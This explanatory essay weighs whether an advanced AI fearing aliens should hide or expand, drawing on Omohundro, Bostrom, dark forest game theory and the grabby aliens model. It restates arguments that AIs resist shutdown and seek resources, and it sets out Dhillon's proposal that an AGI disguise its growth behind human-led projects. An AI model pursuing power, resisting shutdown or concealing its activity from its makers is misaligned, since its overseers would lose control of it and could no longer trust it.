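# Should an advanced AI worried about aliens hide or expand?

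## The choice between hiding and expanding

An advanced AI that cannot rule out the existence of aliens must decide how much of the universe to use. Gathering matter, energy and territory would make it stronger but easier to see, while staying small and keeping its emissions low would make it hard to find but weak if found. Nobody has built an AI that faces this choice, and astronomers have never confirmed a sign of an alien civilization. The discussion therefore draws on astrophysics, game theory and many forum arguments. Most of these arguments are about civilizations in general, so applying them to an AI takes a further inference.

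The choice is starkest for an AI with a bounded goal, meaning one that limited resources can satisfy, apart from whatever the AI spends on protecting the result. Suppose its makers gave it the job of keeping one archive intact for as long as the Sun shines, and it has plenty of power and faces no threats on Earth. Such an AI seems to have no use for other planets or stars. But an alien agent able to destroy the archive may exist, and it may be older and stronger than the AI. The AI can expand to prepare for that agent's arrival, or it can hide to try to avoid being found.

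### Why almost any goal calls for resources

The case for expanding starts from an argument that doesn't involve aliens. *The Basic AI Drives*, by the computer scientist Steve Omohundro (2007), claims that sufficiently advanced AI systems of any design will tend to protect themselves and acquire resources unless something explicitly counteracts the tendency. *AGI-08 Talk* (Omohundro 2009), the transcript of a conference talk on the paper, gives the example of a robot whose only goal is to play chess. The robot can't play if it is switched off, so it has a reason to resist being switched off. More computing power would improve its chess, so it has a reason to acquire more. The same reasoning applies to other goals, because space, time, matter and free energy (energy that can do work) help with almost all of them. A system that pursues only its own goal has no built-in reason to avoid hurting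 others to get these resources.

*Rational agents have universal drives* (2013), posted on Omohundro's website, adds that an agent does better to acquire resources early, because it can then use them for longer and can stop others from using them. The second reason assumes that the AI has rivals, who may later take any matter it leaves alone.

The archive AI looks like an exception, since extra resources would not make the archive any more of an archive. But the philosopher Nick Bostrom, who developed Omohundro's argument under the name instrumental convergence, denied that modest goals prevent expansion. *Superintelligence 12*, a reading group's summary of a chapter of his 2014 book, gives the standard example of an AI that wants only ten paperclips. After making them, the AI can still become more certain of the count, and any gain in certainty scores higher than stopping. Each check adds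 less certainty than the one before, but if nothing else competes for the AI's effort, it keeps checking and building equipment for more checks.

Bostrom made another point that fits the archive better. An agent whose goal concerned only one small region of space could still use everything outside it, by turning outside matter into defences. Expanding would also take few resources once the agent could build a self-replicating probe, a spacecraft that makes copies of itself from local materials. One successful launch could in principle start the settlement of a large part of the observable universe, so even slight gains in safety would justify it. This argument assumes that nobody else lives there.

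In *UFAI cannot be the Great Filter*, a 2012 discussion on the forum LessWrong, a commenter suggested giving an AI the goal of making everyone on Earth as happy as possible for as long as the Sun lasts. The AI could seemingly finish this task by stimulating everyone's pleasure centres and blowing up the Sun, then shut down. Another commenter replied that an AI maximizing its chance of success would not stop there if it could send out probes using few resources, because the Sun might have survived or aliens might restore it.

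It is a joke, but the aliens in it change the argument. Each recount reduces an AI's doubt about its own paperclips, but not the chance that a rival turns up, which may well grow over a long enough period. So the archive AI has a lasting reason to hold more than the archive needs, and how much more depends on the strength of an opponent it has never observed.

*Instrumental Divergence*, by the philosopher J. Dmitri Gallow, disputes the general argument. Gallow used decision theory to ask what an agent would tend to choose if its desires were picked at random. He found that it would be biased towards choices that leave less to luck and towards keeping its present desires, among other things. But he did not conclude that such an agent is more likely than not to promote its own survival or seek resources. The natural reply is that resources affect what an agent can do later, which a model of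 a single choice leaves out. The dispute matters less for the archive AI, because its goal is not random. It has something to protect, for a long time, against a possible opponent.

The argument for expanding applies even to goals that are modest in scale if they are open-ended in time, but it gives little reason to expand when the deadline is near. An AI whose job is to guard an archive until Friday gains nothing from sending out a fleet that will arrive in a thousand years.

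Bostrom also acknowledged that if an agent cannot be sure it has no powerful rivals, strategic considerations complicate its reasons for acquiring resources in ways that nobody yet fully understood. A late starter, for instance, may find that others have already taken everything within reach. Expanding could also provoke a rival, a risk absent from the chess robot and paperclip maker examples.

### Why resources expose their owner

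The energy a machine uses ends up as waste heat, which the machine must get rid of to avoid overheating, normally by radiating it into space as infrared light. A bigger computer or a stronger defence gives off more waste heat. Humanity uses roughly 20 trillion watts. The Sun puts out something like 20 trillion times as much, and an agent that used a sizeable share of that would glow in the infrared on the scale of a star.

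People usually picture such an agent using a Dyson sphere, a shell or, more plausibly, a swarm of collectors that captures some or all of a star's light. In 1960 the physicist Freeman Dyson suggested that astronomers look for the infrared glow of such structures. The covering fraction is the share of the star's light that the collectors intercept. With a covering fraction of a tenth, the star would look about a tenth dimmer in visible light from far away, and the collectors would re-emit the captured energy as infrared. The star and its collectors together would therefore look redder than the star alone.

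In 1964 the Soviet astronomer Nikolai Kardashev proposed a rough scale that ranks civilizations by how much energy they use. In its common modern version, a Type I civilization uses the energy available on its planet, a Type II uses the whole output of its star, and a Type III uses the output of its galaxy. A technosignature is any observable sign of technology, such as unexplained infrared light or a radio signal. Other things being equal, each step up the Kardashev scale makes a civilization's technosignature larger.

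Settlement also reveals a civilization, because it spreads. The expansion front is the edge of the region that the civilization has physically reached. The light front is the edge of the region that light from its first visible activity has reached, and it is always ahead of the expansion front because no ship can outrun light. If a civilization expands at half the speed of light, a star 1,000 light years away could receive the first light after 1,000 years and the first ships after 2,000. Anyone living there would have 1,000 years to notice the civilization before its ships arrived, provided the early activity was bright enough to see.

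One participant in the LessWrong thread claimed that nobody can expand and hide at once. When challenged, the participant made a weaker claim, which is the one worth testing, that doing both well is hard because farming suns leaves heat that is visible from far away and takes a lot of resources to eliminate.

### When safety for one is danger for another

Suppose the archive AI surrounds its star with collectors and settles the ten nearest systems, purely as a precaution. A distant observer sees a fast-growing power. The observer cannot tell the AI's goal from the infrared light, and the ships, factories and energy that guard an archive would work equally well in an invasion. This gives the observer a reason to arm, or to attack while it still can, and the AI may be in more danger than before it expanded.

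Political scientists call this a security dilemma, in which the steps one party takes for its own safety make others less safe, and the others respond. The term comes from John Herz, who wrote about states in 1950. Distance makes the dilemma worse between stars, because an observer 1,000 light years away sees the AI as it was 1,000 years ago, has to guess how much it has grown since, and would wait 2,000 years for the answer to any question. Distance also makes the dilemma milder, because an attack would have to cross the same 1,000 light years.

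Hiding avoids provoking anyone, but it also gives up deterrence. Omohundro mentions researcher Carl Shulman's idea that an agent might deliberately add to its goals a preference for retaliating against anyone who harms it, even when retaliating leaves it worse off. The preference deters others only if the agent reveals it. An AI that hides its existence cannot do that, so it has to rely on not being found.

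For an agent with a bounded goal, the choice comes down to comparing two products. Let q be the chance that a hostile rival ever reaches or locates the agent if it hides, and w the chance that the agent then loses what it protects. Let Q and W be the same two chances if it expands. Expansion is the safer course only if

Q × W < q × w.

If hiding carries a 1% chance of discovery followed by certain defeat, and expanding carries a 50% chance of discovery, then expanding is safer only if the added resources bring the chance of defeat after discovery below 2%. Nobody knows the real values of these four probabilities, and much of the disagreement between those who favor hiding and those who favor expanding is about their likely size. An agent with an unbounded goal must also count everything it could have done with the resources it left alone, which pushes it towards expansion even where hiding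 would be safer.

How well hiding or expanding works also depends on what others do. In game theory, an equilibrium is a set of choices, one for each party, in which no party can do better by changing only its own. Universal silence is an equilibrium if nobody gains by speaking up or spreading out while everyone else stays silent. Universal expansion is one if a party that stayed small among expanders would do worse. Both conditions may hold at once. An equilibrium need not be good for anyone. For example, two states that arm against each other can both end up poorer and no safer, yet neither dares to stop first.

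### Who has asked the question about an AI

The LessWrong thread began with a post about the Great Filter, the name for whatever stops almost all matter from giving rise to lasting, expanding life. The post argued that the filter is not unfriendly AI ("UFAI"), meaning AI whose goals are hostile or indifferent to human flourishing. An AI that destroyed its makers would itself expand, so if this happened often, the sky would not look empty. This argument assumes that such AIs expand visibly. A commenter soon suggested that if nobody knows who started first, several powers might be colonizing the galaxy while each keeps quiet for fear of an older one. The discussion that followed includes a small game with a hundred players in separate rooms, and mostly refers to "civilisations", possibly ruled by AIs.

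In *Extraterrestrial Artificial Intelligence*, the economist Wim Naudé (2023) treats the AI as the alien. If intelligence on Earth leads to AI that improves itself and spreads through the galaxy, and if Earth is nothing special, then the same has probably happened elsewhere, perhaps with a head start of hundreds of millions of years. Any advanced civilization that humans meet would then probably be an AI. These are big assumptions, and Naudé calls the exercise a thought experiment. He then gives two reasons for thinking that such an AI would be dangerous.

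One case for hiding rests on the dark forest argument, which holds that civilizations stay silent because any that reveals itself risks being destroyed by another. In a game Naudé adopts from earlier work, Earth either broadcasts or stays silent, and an alien that hears a broadcast can reply, ignore it or strike. The alien gains from striking because this prevents a possible future attack, so Earth's best choice is silence. This result depends heavily on the payoffs assumed. Naudé notes that a strike could reveal the striker's location, but the payoffs don't account for that risk separately.

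Naudé's other reason is colonization. Resources are finite, natural selection may favour civilizations that spread, and a civilization that stays at home may eventually face a neighbour that has expanded. Naudé quotes Miller and Felton, who wrote in 2017 that settling the neighbourhood "might be a prudent means of self-defense" even for a peaceful species. One of the proposals Naudé uses to explain why no such settlers have arrived is the grabby aliens model, in which fast, visible expanders exist but are still too far away.

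In the conclusion, Naudé recommends faster AI development, and economic growth until humanity can expand into the galaxy, but also suggests that it may be wise to keep radio silence and avoid looking like a rapidly expanding civilization. Citing Baum and colleagues, Naudé explains in a footnote that aliens who saw humanity as expansive might attack before it grew into a threat. Naudé does not explain how humanity could expand without appearing to.

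Naudé concedes that both arguments may rely too much on human ways of thinking. AIs did not evolve under the pressures that shaped people, and might prefer to collaborate with one another or keep apart. They might also have no need to travel, if they can learn what they want by remote sensing and make what they need from local matter. Such an AI would stay small even if it weren't trying to hide.

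More recent forum posts consider what a superintelligence built on Earth would do if it could not tell whether aliens exist, where they are or how they reason. One proposal is that it might spare humanity, because powerful aliens could someday judge it by how it had treated its makers. The proposal barely discusses hiding, but it bears on the choice because good conduct works as a signal only if others can observe it. An AI that followed this reasoning would want at least some evidence of itself to be visible.

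These discussions contain three positions. The case for concealment is that discovery is the main danger, so an agent should keep its emissions and its changes to its surroundings low and accept having fewer resources. The case for loud expansion is that strength and territory protect better than obscurity, so an agent should settle other star systems and use their energy even though others can see it. The case for quiet expansion is that an agent can gain much of the territory without the exposure by settling other systems but keeping its energy use and construction there too small to see from afar.

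## The case for staying hidden

The best-known argument for hiding comes from Liu Cixin's novel *The Dark Forest*, published in Chinese in 2008. One character, Luo Ji, has to found a science of how civilizations treat each other, and an older scientist gives him two axioms, quoted in a review on the book site Fiction Unbound. The first is that "survival is the primary need of civilization", and the second is that civilizations keep growing while the amount of matter in the universe stays the same. She also names two ideas he will need, the chain of suspicion and the technological explosion, and leaves him to work out the rest.

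### The dark forest argument

The argument for hiding starts from two assumptions. A civilization will give up almost anything to avoid extinction, and because matter is finite and every civilization grows, any other civilization is a competitor, now or eventually. If civilization A discovers civilization B, A can't tell whether B is peaceful, because a hostile B would send the same friendly message as a peaceful one. B has the same problem with A. Each also has to wonder what the other suspects, so two peaceful civilizations could still frighten each other into a fight. This is called the chain of suspicion, and according to a summary in Discover magazine, it is the main obstacle to an agreement to cooperate. People on Earth can break such chains by talking, trading and watching each other for years, but the delay in every exchange between distant stars makes that far harder.

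A could accept this if it were sure of staying ahead, but the technological explosion means it can't be. A weak civilization may become dangerous in less time than a message takes to travel between them. Two thousand years ago, nobody on Earth had electric power, let alone nuclear weapons. B's weakness therefore doesn't make it safe to ignore, and the novel concludes that A's safest course is to destroy B at once. Any civilization that reasons this way knows that others may too, so it keeps quiet. The title compares the universe to a dark forest full of armed hunters who shoot any other living thing they find.

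Liu gave the argument its name, but versions of it are older. In 1983 the astronomer and novelist David Brin surveyed explanations for the silence of the sky, including "deadly probes", self-replicating machines that destroy other civilizations. In the 1990s Charles Pellegrino and George Zebrowski reasoned in their novel *The Killing Star* that a rock moving at a third of the speed of light would wreck a planet and almost nothing could stop it, so a civilization that found a neighbour should fire first. *Redshifted civilizations, galactic empires, and the Fermi paradox* (2025) treats hiding and deadly probes as two responses to the same fear. A civilization travelling at close to the speed of light would get almost no warning of an attacker, so it would have to stay undetectable or destroy possible enemies in advance.

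Game theorists, including Navarro and Pereau in *Game Theory Narratives of the Three-Body Trilogy* (2026), have since turned Liu's story into formal models. Changkun Ou's *Dark Forest Theory* (2026), whose proofs have been checked by computer, separates the argument for keeping quiet from the argument for attacking. Ou first shows that the novel's two axioms don't produce a dark forest by themselves. Civilizations that put survival first and compete for finite matter could still live in peace if they could verify each other's intentions, if somebody enforced treaties, if surprise attacks nearly always failed, or if they could talk often enough to make cooperation worthwhile. The dark forest argument works only if none of these four conditions holds.

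Even then, Ou finds that shooting on sight makes sense only under particular conditions, mostly to do with how often strikes succeed. Silence needs much less. Let d be the amount by which broadcasting raises the chance of detection, and e the amount by which detection raises the chance of extinction. Let M be the loss from extinction, B the benefits of contact and C the cost of hiding. Hiding beats broadcasting exactly when

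d × e × M > B + C.

Suppose broadcasting raises the chance of detection by two percentage points, and detection raises the chance of extinction by ten. Broadcasting then raises the chance of extinction by 0.2 percentage points, so hiding is better if extinction is more than 500 times as bad as giving up contact and making the effort to stay quiet. A civilization that values survival far above everything else will hide even if it believes that only some aliens are hostile.

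Ou's civilizations, though, are choosing whether to broadcast. An AI deciding whether to expand has more to give up, because C includes the value of every star it leaves alone. If its goal is unbounded, those stars may be most of what it could ever have, which would make C nearly as large as M. With the numbers above, hiding would be the better choice only if the value of those stars to the AI were less than one five-hundredth of M. An AI that guards one archive easily meets this condition.

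### Selection against the conspicuous

In the dark forest argument, civilizations stay silent because they reason that they should. The physicist Beatriz Gato-Rivera similarly conjectured that all advanced civilizations choose to be undetectable. In *Too Damned Quiet?* (2011), the physicist Adrian Kent added that natural selection could produce silence without such a choice. If species from different planets sometimes meet, and the meetings often end in extinction, then those that advertise themselves will tend to disappear. The survivors will mostly be inconspicuous, including some that never decided to hide but lacked the initiative to call out or travel.

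On Earth the most successful species are not generally the best hidden. Kent argued that space would be different because inhabited planets are probably very far apart, and a predator may have no easy way of finding one unless its inhabitants reveal it. If so, the best way to avoid losing a contest for resources is to keep anyone from noticing those resources.

Ou simulated this mechanism in an artificial universe of a hundred civilizations. A tenth were hostile and struck whatever they detected, and newcomers copied the habits of survivors. The share that broadcast fell from 70% to 5% or less in all twelve runs. When Ou removed the hostile civilizations and made contact rewarding enough, most kept broadcasting. In another version, civilizations learned from what they saw. Newcomers arrived believing that hardly anyone strikes, so they broadcast, and typically only 13% of them lasted a hundred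 time steps. That result is discouraging for a newly built AI, but it follows from including hostile civilizations in the model, and Ou says the simulations aren't evidence about the universe.

Kent also saw that his argument could undermine itself. Even a stealthy conquest of a conspicuous planet leaves a clue, because the planet goes quiet, and observers elsewhere may conclude that a conqueror now lives there. If that risk deters every predator, noisy species can keep broadcasting safely. To avoid this result, Kent supposed a mixture in which some species attack anything they see, others lie in wait for attackers, and the rest do neither. This would suppress conspicuous life without wiping it out, though he admitted it wasn't evident that selection would produce such a mixture.

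He had another reason to expect attacks. Even a species that only wants to be left alone may decide to silence a noisy neighbour before the noise draws predators. Moving away would mean searching for a new home, and the search could itself attract attention.

Kent argued that if life is common, a typical species that stops to think should expect others to be more advanced and to win a fight. Since losing probably means extinction, new territory may not be worth even a small risk. He suggested that the species should at least watch for a long time before doing anything visible. The argument applies to an AI with little change, because one built on Earth this century would be younger than almost any rival it might meet, as Naudé's point about head starts implies.

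Kent considered the objection that advanced aliens would have no use for a backward planet. He replied that an empire perhaps wouldn't send its battle fleet, but "three bored undergraduate Sirians armed with borrowed lab equipment" might attack over a holiday. Attackers need little motive when an attack is trivial for them. This argument assumes that interstellar travel becomes easy enough for students, and nobody knows whether it will.

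### The game with a hundred rooms

Kent's argument about rank doesn't show how pessimistic an agent must be for hiding to be the better choice. A commenter in the 2012 LessWrong thread *UFAI cannot be the Great Filter* reduced the question to a game that can answer this. A hundred people sit in separate rooms. One of them is the strongest, but none of them knows who. Each chooses to expand or to hide. If the strongest player expands, that player gets a large payoff and everyone else gets nothing. If the strongest player hides, everyone who hid gets a small payoff and everyone who expanded gets nothing.

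The commenter said only that expanding wasn't obviously the best choice. Putting letters to the payoffs shows when it is. Call the large payoff L and the small one s, and let q now stand for the chance that the strongest player, if it is somebody else, hides. A player who expands gets L if it happens to be the strongest, which has a chance of 1 in 100, and otherwise gets nothing. Expanding is therefore worth L/100 on average. A player who hides gets s if it is the strongest, and also gets s if somebody else is the strongest and hides. Together these chances come to (1 + 99q)/100. So hiding pays when

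s(1 + 99q) > L.

The 99 is there because each player has 99 rivals and is as likely as any of them to be the strongest. A player that puts its own chance of being the strongest at p should hide when q is greater than

(L/s − 1) × p/(1 − p).

This version also covers an agent that may have no rivals, since an agent alone in the galaxy is the strongest one there. The table gives the value q must exceed for an agent with a 1 in 100 chance of being the strongest, and for one with an even chance.

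| Large payoff L | Threshold for q if p is 1 in 100 | Threshold for q if p is 1 in 2 |
|---|---|---|
| 1.01s (s is 99% of L) | 0.0001 | 0.01 |
| 2s | 0.01 | hiding never pays |
| 50s | 0.495 | hiding never pays |
| 100s or more | hiding never pays | hiding never pays |

The top row describes an agent with a bounded goal that already has 99% of what it could get. It should hide even if it thinks the strongest player almost certainly expands. The archive AI is in this position, even if it believes it is probably alone. An agent should expand, whatever it thinks of the others, if it would get twice as much from winning as from hiding and gives itself an even chance of being the strongest.

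When L lies between s and 100s, universal hiding and universal expansion are both equilibria. If everyone hides, a player who switches to expanding swaps a certain s for a 1 in 100 chance of L, and loses on average if L is less than 100s. If everyone expands, a player who switches to hiding gets s instead of L in the one case where it would have won, and loses on average if L is more than s. The threshold for q is the tipping point between the two equilibria, but the game doesn't determine which one the galaxy is in. The absence of visible expanders is ambiguous evidence, because it makes it more likely both that any strong rival hides, which favours hiding, and that there is no rival, which favours expanding.

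Another commenter objected that the payoffs were unrealistic. Stars burn their fuel whether or not anyone uses it, so a galaxy of hiders wastes most of the available energy. Expansion must therefore yield more in total than a hundred hiders get between them, and the winner could share the gains. In the terms used here, L is greater than 100s, and hiding is never the better choice. The game's author accepted the point about totals but not the one about sharing. A winner does better by keeping everything, everybody can foresee this, and nobody can negotiate a deal beforehand without revealing itself. The objector suggested that agents who reason alike might coordinate without talking, an idea from decision theory. The author asked to see the reasoning worked through, but nobody in the thread did so.

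The author replied by appealing to risk aversion. L and s should measure how much a player values an outcome, which need not be proportional to the amount of territory. Most people would turn down a plan with a 50% chance of colonizing Mars and a 50% chance of wiping out humanity, even though success would give them a second planet. An agent that values territory in proportion to its size should expand, but hiding may be wise for a risk-averse agent. If every agent is risk-averse, universal hiding can be an equilibrium.

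Caution can make hiding the better choice, but ordinary caution isn't enough when a whole galaxy is at stake. Suppose an agent values territory by its square root, so that four times as much territory is only twice as good. If the winner gets 1,000 times what a hider keeps, L is about 32s and hiding is better once q passes 0.31. But a galaxy has something like 100 billion stars, and a hider may keep only one. L is then over 300,000s for the same agent, and with 99 rivals hiding is never better. For hiding to be better at that scale, stars beyond the first must add almost no value for the agent, which in practice requires a bounded goal or one very close to it. Having more rivals also favors hiding, because each player is less likely to be the strongest. With a million players instead of a hundred, hiding can be better for any L below a million times s.

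### Hunters and settlers

The game also assumes that if the strongest player hides, it destroys everyone who expanded, since they all get nothing. Such a player is a hunter, which stays at home, watches, and strikes what it sees. If the strongest player expands, it is a settler, which takes everything, including the rooms of players who hid. Hiding works against a hunter, which has to notice its target first, but not against a settler, which will eventually reach every star whether or not it knows anybody is there. The archive AI could keep its emissions down perfectly for a million years and still lose the archive to settlers who wanted the planet for building material.

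So q is the chance that the strongest power within reach is a hunter. Several people in the LessWrong thread thought this chance was low. One doubted that camouflage would be much of a defence against a wave of colonization, and thought it was a bad idea to start by assuming that the oldest civilization is in hiding. The other side replied that an old, hidden civilization might have the technology to destroy a younger, expanding one before the expansion reached the older one. The sceptic thought a power able to do that sounded like the leading edge of a colonization wave itself.

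In the game, the strongest power in the galaxy stays at home because it doesn't know it is the strongest. If it knew, it would expand and win. Watching the sky may not settle the matter, because the rivals it fears are the ones that stay hidden. This uncertainty makes hunters possible, but it doesn't make them likely, since an old power that has spent a billion years in fear of an older one has also passed up a billion years of growth. Kent found a related puzzle when he imagined a galaxy of cautious predators with none in charge. Something must have defeated any predator that tried to dominate, and he wondered why the victor hadn't then taken over.

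Brin's deadly probes fall between the two types. They kill as hunters do, but because they copy themselves, they can visit every system as settlers would, and staying dim is little help once a probe is in orbit. Some ways of hiding also work only against rivals that want particular things. Kent suggested that a cautious species might make its planet look barren and useless, which could put off a predator that wants living worlds. A rival with the drives Omohundro described has a use for a barren planet too, so this kind of disguise is less useful if the most powerful aliens are AIs.

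Another argument for hiding in the thread applies to equally matched civilizations. Negotiation is dangerous when either side could win by striking first, because one side may strike as soon as the talks look likely to fail, and the other, expecting this, may strike even earlier. It may therefore be safer to stay hidden even from a civilization one has already spotted, and to pretend not to have noticed it. Both can survive as long as neither is sure what the other knows.

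A single AI might be better than a species at staying hidden. One commenter pointed out that species in nature have no central planning, whereas civilizations can have it and AIs probably would. An AI in charge of all its own parts could keep them all silent, while anyone with a transmitter could break a civilization's silence.

### An AI that hides behind people

Rupendra Dhillon, an independent researcher, has applied the dark forest argument to artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning an AI with abilities as broad as a person's. *A Silent Universe and the Future of AGI* (2025), in the *Journal of Ethics and Emerging Technologies*, is partly addressed to such a system. It starts from the drives that Omohundro and Bostrom described, which would lead an AI to use energy and so become visible. Older intelligences might see the AI's heavy energy use, fast expansion or break with its biological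 makers as signs of a new rival and destroy it, so exposure could be the greatest threat the AI faces.

Dhillon proposes that the AI hide among humans. It would keep its energy use and signals within what an outside observer would expect from a developing biological species, and it would grow only through projects that people appear to lead, such as research stations or a lunar base. It would avoid both sudden leaps and unusual stagnation, since either could stand out. This disguise depends on the claim that observers may dismiss biological life as a competitor, because it is slow to copy itself and hard to move between stars, while treating a free-standing machine intelligence as a danger. The AI would then have a selfish reason to keep humanity alive and thriving, since it would lose its disguise without people.

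The claim about the watchers is the weak point, because Dhillon offers analogies from animal camouflage but no evidence for it. A hunter that strikes at any sign of technology would also strike an AI surrounded by people. Hiding among people could even do harm, because the AI would share whatever attention they attract. Kent listed the messages people have already sent to the stars on purpose, beginning with one from the Arecibo radio telescope in 1974. A settler taking the planet apart would not care whether it belonged to humans or to a machine. Dhillon acknowledges that the exercise is a thought experiment about the worst case, not a forecast. The article says that silence "may constitute a Nash equilibrium for a newcomer", but gives no payoffs that would allow readers to check this.

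Dhillon makes one claim that would apply to any AI, however advanced. No intelligence can ever be certain that nobody is watching, so restraint stays rational forever, as long as there is some chance that detection would be fatal. But "some chance" is not enough, because in the game with a hundred rooms, an agent that stands to gain fifty times as much by expanding should hide only if the chance of a hunter is at least about one half. Only an agent with a nearly satisfied goal should hide because of a remote possibility. The same uncertainty also supports expanding, since an AI can't be certain that no settler is on its way, and a million years of restraint would waste time it could have spent preparing. Dam (2026), in *First Attack, Final Offensive*, proves a similar result for an agent deciding whether to strike a neighbour it has located. Unless the agent knows that every alternative would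 destroy it, another choice is better in some possible world that fits everything it has seen.

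## The case for expanding

People who favour expansion mostly think that settlers are a bigger danger than hunters, and that hiding can't stop settlers. They expect others to settle any territory an agent leaves empty. They also argue that many star systems are harder to destroy than one, and that spreading industry and observatories over a wide region brings strength and early warning.

### Settlers don't wait for a signal

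The dark forest argument depends on attackers that hold back until somebody reveals a location. Matthew Barnett, who has written on the Effective Altruism Forum about the risks of alien signals, argued that hostile expanders wouldn't wait for a message before striking. An expander will reach every star eventually, so it would learn little of use from a message, and Barnett saw no significant risk in sending one. A message could still lead an expander to target Earth sooner, though, and the argument doesn't cover hunters that don't expand. Barnett doubted that many such hunters exist, based on the grabby aliens model.

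A commenter in *Dark Forest Theories*, a discussion on LessWrong, thought that hiding would come too late. A civilization with the energy of a whole star could easily send self-copying probes to every system in its galaxy within a few million years. It could also build telescopes big enough to spot life on distant planets. Galaxies are billions of years old, so a civilization that wanted to do this would probably have scouted every planet before any newcomers evolved.

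Hostile probes that reached Earth long ago would have had ample time to sterilize it, but life is still here. An AI built on Earth can therefore infer that hostile settlers probably haven't crossed this galaxy yet. The ones it has to worry about will start later or come from other galaxies.

In *The Cosmological Hart-Tipler Conjecture*, Kipping (2026) calculated how few such settlers it would take to fill the universe. His model has three inputs: how often a galaxy launches a self-spreading wave, how fast the wave travels, and the earliest date at which a launch is possible. It assumes that any galaxy a wave reaches stops producing observers like us. The chance that a galaxy is still untouched is e^(−X), where X is the average number of waves that would have started in it or reached it by now. X grows roughly with the cube of the speed, because a wave that travels twice as fast covers eight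 times the volume. If waves travel at a tenth of the speed of light and could start 4.5 billion years after the Big Bang, launches from about one galaxy in a million would be enough to have filled half the universe by now. At close to the speed of light, one in a billion would be enough.

Hiding can explain an empty sky only if almost everybody hides. The astronomer Jason Wright and colleagues use the term "monocultural fallacy" for explanations that need every civilization to make the same choice. Carl Sagan and William Newman suggested in 1983 that some civilizations might build probes that prey on other probes, but Kipping cites later work by Duncan Forgan, who found that predators generally don't reduce the number of probes much. An agent might also survive in a gap that settlers skipped. Several simulations of galactic settlement leave such gaps, partly because some worlds suit settlers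 better than others. Kipping thinks this matters less for machines, which are less restricted in where they can settle.

None of this shows that anyone has launched a wave. The fact that nobody has taken Earth is some evidence that launches are rare, but it is weaker than it looks because observers like us could only find themselves in an untouched galaxy.

### The grabby aliens model

In *If Loud Aliens Explain Human Earliness, Quiet Aliens Are Also Rare*, Hanson, Martin and colleagues (2021) tried to estimate how common expanding civilizations are. They call a civilization loud if it expands fast, lasts long and visibly changes the regions it occupies. A quiet civilization fails at least one of these tests, so it may be hiding, stuck at home or dead. The loud civilizations in their model are "grabby", meaning that they all expand at the same speed until they meet, and no civilization like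 ours arises inside their territory.

They expect some civilizations to behave this way because species, cultures and organizations on Earth have tended to spread into empty territory. Those that did often left more successors, whatever the individuals wanted. The chance that any one civilization becomes grabby may be tiny, but the few that do would affect the universe far more than all the others. *The Search for Technosignatures* (2026), a review, draws on earlier modelling by the physicist S. Jay Olson to make the similar point that one ambitious civilization among hundreds of galaxies is enough. This reasoning about selection is a weak guide to what a single AI will do, since an AI under central control has no competing lineages inside it, but a better guide to what that AI will meet.

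The group estimated each of the model's three numbers from something people can already observe. One is n, the number of "hard steps", which are very unlikely events that evolution has to get through before advanced life appears. The chance of finishing them all within a time T is proportional to T^n, so if n is 6, a planet with twice as much time has 64 times the chance. On a planet where all the steps succeeded, the time each step took and the time left after the last one should be about equal. Life appeared roughly 0.4 billion years after Earth became habitable, which suggests about 12 steps. Complex life has roughly 1.1 billion years left here, which suggests about 4. The group took 6 as its middle estimate.

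About 95% of stars last longer than the Sun, some of them roughly two thousand times longer. If planets around these stars can support life, nearly all advanced life should appear far in the future, which makes humans strangely early. Hanson and colleagues explain this by arguing that grabby civilizations will soon fill the universe, so advanced life can arise in an empty region only before then.

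"If Loud Aliens Explain Human Earliness, Quiet Aliens Are Also Rare" estimates the birth rate of grabby civilizations by treating humanity's date as a typical starting date for one. It infers their speed from the fact that astronomers see no alien territory. Slow expanders would appear as altered patches of sky, mostly larger than the full moon. Fast ones arrive soon after their own light, so few observers see them coming. The paper therefore concludes that grabby civilizations expand at more than half the speed of light. On these estimates, they already control 40–50% of the universe, each will end up with between 100,000 and 30 million galaxies, and humanity's descendants could meet one in 200 million to 2 billion years.

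Their argument that quiet civilizations are also rare starts from a ratio. Grabby civilizations presumably develop out of quiet ones, so let R be the number of quiet civilizations for each one that turns grabby. Grabby civilizations are so far apart that R must exceed 10,000 for us to expect that even one other quiet civilization has ever existed in this galaxy. For us to expect one to be active now, R must exceed 10 million, assuming quiet civilizations last a million years on average. So anyone who gives humanity a 1 in 1,000 chance of becoming grabby should think that this galaxy has probably never contained any aliens.

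That would be good news for an AI worried about hunters, since hunters are quiet. But a million years is a poor assumption for the lifetime of a civilization that hides to survive. If hiders last indefinitely, the relevant threshold is 10,000, and a galaxy with a hundred of them would need an R of about a million. A believer in the dark forest could still argue that R is that large because hunters kill nearly everyone who starts to expand. The model can't rule this out, but it does show how thorough the hunters would have to be.

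Others have questioned the model's basic assumptions. Kipping notes that Mills and colleagues forcefully challenged the hard-steps idea in 2025, and his own calculation does not use it. Hanson and colleagues concede that expanders might change their territory in ways too subtle for astronomers to have noticed, in which case we could not infer their speed from the empty sky. *Autonomous AI-Cosmoindustry and the Quiet Expansion Filter* (2026) adds that if expansion is usually hard to see, an empty sky is also weaker evidence that nobody is expanding.

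That last possibility would give little reassurance to an AI that hides, because settlers it cannot see also take territory. *Longtermist implications of aliens Space-Faring Civilizations*, a forum post, describes the Civ-Saturation Hypothesis, the idea that spacefaring civilizations will claim most resources whether or not humanity's descendants join them. If so, an AI that stays small leaves resources it could have claimed to other civilizations.

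### What waiting costs

How much an AI loses by hiding first and expanding later depends on where its rivals are. Olson (2017), in *Long-term implications of observing an expanding cosmological civilization*, calculated the border between two civilizations that expand at the same speed and don't share galaxies or fight over them, so the first to reach a galaxy keeps it. Citing Omohundro, he argued that even if most alien species were "monks who have forsaken all worldly gain", an accident with a badly designed superintelligence could produce an expanding power.

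The border is wherever both sides arrive at the same moment. If they start together, it is a flat plane halfway between their origins. If one starts earlier by a time T and both travel at speed v, the early starter has already covered a distance of vT when the latecomer sets out. Every point on the border is then farther from the early starter's origin than from the latecomer's by exactly vT. A surface with a constant difference between its distances to two points is a hyperboloid, and here it curves around the latecomer. On the straight line between origins a distance D apart, the latecomer gets

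(D − vT)/2.

Suppose two origins are 100 million light-years apart, both sides expand at half the speed of light, and the expansion of the universe is small enough to ignore. If they start together, they meet 50 million light-years from each origin. If one starts 20 million years late, its rival has already covered 10 million light-years. The two then split the remaining 90 million, meeting 45 million light-years from the latecomer's origin. This example only illustrates the geometry, because Olson's model assumes origins more than about 250 million light-years apart, where matter is spread more evenly. The table gives the latecomer's share for closer and more distant rivals.

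| Distance to the rival (million light-years) | Latecomer's share if both start together | Share after a 20-million-year delay | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12 | 6 | 1 | 83% |
| 100 | 50 | 45 | 10% |
| 3,000 | 1,500 | 1,495 | 0.3% |

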